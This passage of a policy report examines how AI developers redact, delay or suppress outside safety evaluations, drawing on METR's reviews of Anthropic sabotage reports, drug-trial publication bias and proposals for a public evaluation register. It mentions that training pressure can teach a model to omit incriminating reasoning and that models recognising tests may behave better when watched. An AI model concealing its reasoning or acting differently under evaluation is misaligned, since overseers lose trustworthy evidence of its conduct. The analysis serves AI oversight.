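METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges the report's redactions on four points: their general scope, whether the stated reasons hold up, whether they balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they are material to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR accepted Anthropic's two reasons for them, the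 risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers didn't have to suspect hidden cuts elsewhere.

METR then identified the redactions that mattered. Anthropic's case relied partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The evidence included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the hidden evidence, and the public report then mentioned that METR had received the estimate and details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed. METR said that these were the only redactions material to its assessment and that Anthropic was right to make them. Readers therefore knew which missing evidence to consider, which a general assurance would not have told them.

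Comparing two versions of a report shows what the developer removed, but not whether the removed material was true. METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimates, but its questions did turn up a possible error in another claim. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report, which someone with only the public version couldn't have prompted it to do.

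METR (2026) also saw the unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed its redactions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The 2025 review came out 69 days after METR officially received the draft. This one came out 29 days after the date on Anthropic's report, too late to help readers who had to decide on launch day whether to use the model.

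In May 2026, METR published a more critical review. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this. It thought a survey about use of the model provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

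This is very close to item (h), the conclusion that the developer's risk claim is unsupported. METR had also seen non-public material and still found the report's case inadequate, so readers of a redacted document can't assume that the hidden evidence is better than the published evidence.

METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one covering the text it first received and one covering Anthropic's planned revision. METR recommends the first. If it had published only the second, readers might never have learned about weaknesses that Anthropic fixed after METR pointed them out.

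### What Anthropic promises reviewers

Anthropic has since written much of the 2025 procedure into its own rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, says the company will disclose the existence of each redaction in a public risk report. The company aims to justify each one briefly, though often only in "very high-level" terms. The policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction, but the list is open-ended.

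Outside reviewers see much more, including sensitive material. Anthropic will withhold only what it must to comply with legal prohibitions or keep its legal rights. It will ask reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the same four points about redactions that METR covered in 2025. Reviewers can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

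The main weakness is that Anthropic rarely has to hold such a review. Its policy requires one only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. The policy treats a report as significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Evaluation contracts could borrow that definition. At Anthropic, though, the decision about whether a report meets it belongs to the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

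The trust provides some independence. According to Anthropic's change log, since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review, and the choice of reviewers has required its approval. At least 200 employees also see the complete report and can object if the public version is misleading. But all this is company policy, which Anthropic revised four times between February and July 2026.

### What the law requires

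Legislators have mostly regulated the safety documents that developers themselves must publish, such as risk frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks both SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. New York's redaction rules are therefore probably similar to California's.

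| | What the developer may remove | Must it give reasons? | Who keeps the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | Yes, as far as the secret allows | The developer, for five years |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Probably much the same | Probably | Probably the developer |
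| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as in California, including from an auditor's report | Yes, as far as the secret allows | The developer, for five years. For an audit report, as long as a model is in use plus five years |
| EU code of practice | Details that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | No | The developer and the EU's AI Office |

California and Illinois don't list damage to a developer's reputation among the grounds for redaction. Requiring a redaction to be "necessary to protect" something is also a much stricter test than requiring the information to be "non-public". An evaluation contract could copy the clause almost unchanged.

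Illinois also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins (2026) says California and New York have no such requirement. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor unredacted copies of the developer's published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

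However, the developer being audited makes those redactions, and the audit rules give the auditor no right to comment on them. State officials who ask for the report get a copy that the developer may redact on the same grounds. But the bill exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to receive some.

A developer that cut an audit report until it seemed favourable might break another rule in the bill, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's own framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Because the developer must keep the full text, there should be something to compare the public version with. But someone would first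 have to suspect that the redactions were misleading, which is less likely if they were done skilfully.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes almost the opposite approach. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models give their risk reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public may get only a summary, and the developer doesn't have to mark or explain what it left out. In California, the public can weigh the gaps, but perhaps no official has read what is missing. A developer could easily follow both approaches.

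None of these rules gives an outside evaluator the right to publish its own report or to deposit the full text with anyone. The evaluator needs a contract clause for that, ideally one that requires the complete report to be sent to a government institute on the day the redacted version comes out.

If the developer insists on keeping the full version itself, the evaluator can publish a hash of it, as Anthropic does for the software flaws it reports, so that readers can detect any later change to the text. But a reader can sometimes work out a short redaction from the hash. If the only thing missing is a whole-number percentage, a reader can fill in each of the 101 possible values, compute the hash of each version and see which one matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the full text before computing the hash, and keeping that string secret too.

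## How results are suppressed without a redaction, and how that shows

Readers can ask about a marked redaction because they can see that something is missing. But a developer can also keep a finding out of a report before anyone writes it down, or stop the whole report. Both have innocent explanations, so a single case rarely proves suppression.

| What happens | Innocent explanation | Visible sign | Countermeasure |
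|---|---|---|---|
| The developer narrows the scope | Time is short, and some systems have nothing to do with the question | The report covers less than the developer's safety claim | Publish the scope the evaluator asked for next to the one it got |
| The developer picks a lenient evaluator | Few organisations have the skills | A critical evaluator stops appearing in system cards | Let someone else choose, and rotate evaluators |
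| The developer delays | Its engineers are busy with the launch or with a repair | The report comes out after the model does | Deadlines, and a log of who was holding the file |
| The developer ends the engagement | An emergency, a budget cut or a real breach of the rules | An announced evaluation has no report | A right to publish what the evaluator has found so far |
| The developer limits contact with staff | Employees may reveal unrelated secrets | The report relies on documents and official answers | Publish how many interviews the evaluator requested and got |
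| The evaluator holds back to keep its access | The evidence was weak | Usually none | A second reader, and funding and access that don't depend on the result |

Earlier sections described several arrangements that can suppress results without a redaction. OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, the companies in METR's pilot could leave without anyone disclosing it, and Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised.

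The choice of evaluator is especially hard to judge from outside, because every published report may be honest. Suppose a monitor has a serious flaw, and each competent evaluator has a one in five chance of missing it. A developer hires five evaluators, who work independently, and publishes only the report it likes best. The chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), so the developer could usually publish a clean report by a competent and honest evaluator. Readers would not see the problem unless they knew about the other four tests.

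### Drug companies' rights over trial results

Researchers have measured this problem well in medicine, because ethics committees and regulators keep documents that most journal readers never see. One is the trial protocol, which sets out how researchers will run the trial and often who may publish the results.

Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) read the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, and compared them with the published articles. In 22 trials, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 protocols contained different constraints, such as a right to review the text. In 16 trials, the sponsor could see the data as they came in, and in 16 others it could stop the trial at any time for any reason.

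None of the articles mentioned these constraints. According to *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post on the study, none said that the investigators had seen all the data or could publish without the sponsor's approval. Protocols from 2004 were no less restrictive. Of these, 61 per cent gave the sponsor ownership or a right of approval, and 32 per cent had other constraints.

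A national drug industry body responded by accusing the researchers of scientific misconduct, Gornall reported in the *BMJ*. But a much larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), later found similar constraints in other countries. It examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those agreements let the company disapprove or at least review a manuscript. The study counted the two powers together because the wording was often ambiguous, so the figure doesn't show how many companies had a veto.

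Articles seldom told readers about the agreements. Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 published trials with their protocols and found that 197 of the articles didn't mention the agreement. In 25 articles, a statement suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols contradicted 18 of these statements. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* reports that more recent trials have similar constraints and that researchers never told the trial participants about them.

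All this shows what companies had the power to do. To find out whether results actually went missing, someone has to compare the published articles with a complete list of trials.

### The 74 antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues (2008) made that comparison in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial results, including unfavorable ones. The researchers searched for journal articles matching the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which covered 12,564 patients.

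| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The published articles reported 48 of 51 trials as positive, or 94 per cent. The FDA counted 38 of 74 as positive, or 51 per cent. The articles also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective than the FDA's data did. The drugs still worked better than a placebo, so selective publication exaggerated a real effect.

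The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Journal rejection is a weaker explanation for missing AI evaluations, because an evaluator can publish a report on its own website.

A public list of trials would have been enough to expose the 22 unpublished ones, but not the 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as a success, because those trials had been published. Turner and colleagues found those articles only because the FDA had the results. An AI evaluation likewise needs both a public record that it took place and a full report held by someone other than the developer.

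### How far registration has helped

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that the researchers didn't register in advance. A 2007 US law requires the results of many trials to be posted on a public website, generally within a year of completion.

Publication has become more honest since then. Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated their comparison for four newer antidepressants. Of 15 trials that the FDA didn't consider positive, seven had articles that reported them as not positive, compared with three of 36 in the earlier study. Registration may not explain all of this large improvement, and the other eight trials were still missing or misleadingly reported.

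Many researchers also miss the deadline for reporting results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under US law. Only 41 per cent had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported at all. The government could impose fines but hadn't. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results only because the trials had been registered.

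### Licences that forbid publishing a benchmark

Software companies have sometimes suppressed test results through the licence that every customer accepts. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's did poorly. Oracle then added a term to its licence that bars customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied the term, and people in the industry call such terms DeWitt clauses.

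The companies have a reasonable argument, because a database's speed depends heavily on its setup, and a competitor could set it up badly on purpose. But a ban also stops careful testers. Amazon's cloud terms are better because they let customers publish benchmarks if they include everything others need to repeat them. Others can then check whether a test was rigged, and Amazon gets no control over fair tests.

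The ban is easy to find because it is in the licence, but nobody can count the tests that customers ran and never published. In 2003, a New York court stopped the security software company Network Associates from using a similar clause against reviews, largely because the wording misled customers about their rights.

OpenAI's usual terms for publicly released models are less restrictive than a DeWitt clause because they let outsiders publish the results of their own tests. Its confidentiality terms for unreleased models work much like a DeWitt clause, except that the public can't normally read the signed contract.

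### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who is free to publish may still learn little if employees are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to their communication with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his post). Balesni wrote that, in his exit call, the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.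 According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

Wang's explanation differed from the company's. She wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed this access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. Korbak said he believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he didn't think METR was the real issue. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces his post.

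OpenAI rejects these accounts. It said an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes.

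Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep details about former employees private, and an employee who is supposed to talk to an evaluator can still share too much. But Korbak complains that OpenAI didn't give even him the details. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company hasn't said whether it told the three what the additional breach was.

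An employee who doesn't know which conversation wasn't allowed will probably avoid talking to evaluators at all. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but these are fears one would expect.

The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A clear rule would help employees, and it would also make it easier for OpenAI to justify firing someone who breaks it. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI signed METR and three other assessors in November.

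An evaluator can look for this kind of silence by counting how many employees it asked to interview, how many of those interviews the developer refused, and how many the employees declined. It could publish these counts. People decline interviews for many reasons, but a sudden rise in the number declining after a dismissal would be worth asking about.

### Who pays the evaluators

Suppression is hardest to detect when evaluators hold back on their own, which they may do for fear of losing business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) an evaluator's worry about what follows an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

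Evaluators get their money from different sources. METR relies on donations, and its commitments over six months of 2026 were more than five times its contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, which tests how models perform on industry tasks, is a for-profit startup that raised $40 million from investors. Anthropic is paying directly for the embedded work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it was doing so because the work is urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

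Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose such a pool. Each large developer would pay in, for example, 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. The proposal is partly a response to the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company.

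A pool would address two rows of the table, since the developer would neither choose nor pay the evaluator. But the evaluator would still depend on the developer for access, which seems to matter more to METR than money does. Contributors would therefore also have to promise to admit any qualified assessor the fund chose, unless they gave a specific written objection. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors, which would also help if someone outside the industry could impose them.

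Another approach is government licensing. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the idea and helped draft a federal bill that includes it, told CNBC that without it, evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But developers would still pay licensed evaluators, so licensing helps only if the licensing body checks evaluators' work and can punish those who are lenient with a client.

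### The assessment Apollo declined to give

A result can be missing without having been suppressed. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and both organisations said so publicly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a note that Apollo helped write and endorsed. Apollo got access to an early checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments. These would have taken significant time to develop, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. According to the note, the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

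Without that warning, the developer could have quoted only the finding of no egregious misalignment. The statement would have been true, but most readers would have taken it to mean the model had passed.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of the same model for three working days and did report results. It found no sabotage of safety research on its tasks, but said that the model's ability to recognise tests complicated the finding. The snapshot mentioned being in a test in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, though the institute's scenarios differed from Apollo's. Reporting with caveats and declining to report are both defensible, as long as the evaluator tells readers which it chose and why.

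Nothing in the note suggests that Anthropic objected to a finding. But the developer decides when an evaluator gets access, and Apollo had 12 days between the first checkpoint and the model's release on 5 February. An evaluator may run out of time before reaching a conclusion, even if no one blocks its findings. The note gives the dates, so readers can take the time available into account.

The forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for treating Apollo's failure to produce results as a procedural footnote rather than an alarm. Anthropic hardly hid the failure, which has its own heading in the system card. But the post is right that the failure was important, because a leading evaluator couldn't say whether the model was safe and Anthropic released it anyway.

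### A public register of evaluations

Apollo Research also keeps a public list of its system card work on its *A Science of Scheming* page. By August 2026, the list had 16 entries going back two years, including one saying that Apollo had declined to assess Opus 4.6. It had no later entry for an Anthropic model, although Anthropic had released several since. Because the list covers only finished work, it can't show whether Apollo was busy, Anthropic didn't ask, or the two started work and stopped.

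A register could show it if evaluators opened an entry before testing and had to close it later with a result or a reason. The following entries are invented:

| Subject | Opened | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | 2 February | 16 March | Closed: report published on 14 March |
| Monitoring of internal agents | 2 February | 16 March | Overdue: draft with the developer since 1 March |
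| Deception | 9 February | 16 March | Closed: no assessment, because the model recognised the tests |
| Sabotage | 16 February | 30 April | Closed: the developer withdrew access and gave no reason |

Each entry should also list who pays, who may stop publication and what questions the evaluator plans to answer. Readers could then compare those questions with the ones in the final report and notice any that are missing.

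A register like this would show when reports were blocked or long delayed, when evaluators left without public notice, and when a developer hired five evaluators but published one report. The evaluator should file the entries, because the developer has more reason to leave one out. But an evaluator who hopes to return might write "ended by mutual agreement" about a test that the developer cut short. A short list of permitted reasons would make this harder, and the entry could include both sides' accounts if they differ.

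The register would not show tests that never start, perhaps because the developer turned away the evaluator it feared most. It also would not show that the developer narrowed the scope before the entry opened, or that the two sides held an informal trial run without registering it. Nor would it show that an evaluator softened a published conclusion. To detect that, a second reader would need the full text, just as the FDA's files were needed to detect the 11 misleading articles.

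Developers would give up some confidentiality. An entry can reveal that an unreleased model exists and roughly when it will launch, and a subject such as biology can suggest what worries the company. To reduce this exposure, the evaluator could file the full entry with whoever keeps the register, who would at first publish only the evaluator's name, a broad subject and the dates. The keeper would add the names of the developer and the model at launch, or after six months if there was no launch. Without the six-month deadline, a developer could hide a bad result by using the model internally and never releasing it. Competitors might still guess which company a specialist evaluator was working for, but they would learn little that they couldn't learn from job advertisements or rumours.

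A more serious drawback is that some developers might refuse evaluations altogether if they couldn't withdraw without this being disclosed. METR offered companies that option partly for this reason. Drug companies accept registration because they need a regulator's approval and want to publish in journals that require registration, but an AI developer can usually launch a model without either. Evaluators would therefore have to adopt the register together, so that a developer couldn't avoid it by hiring another evaluator. A pooled fund could make registration a condition of payment, and government institutes could start by registering their own tests.
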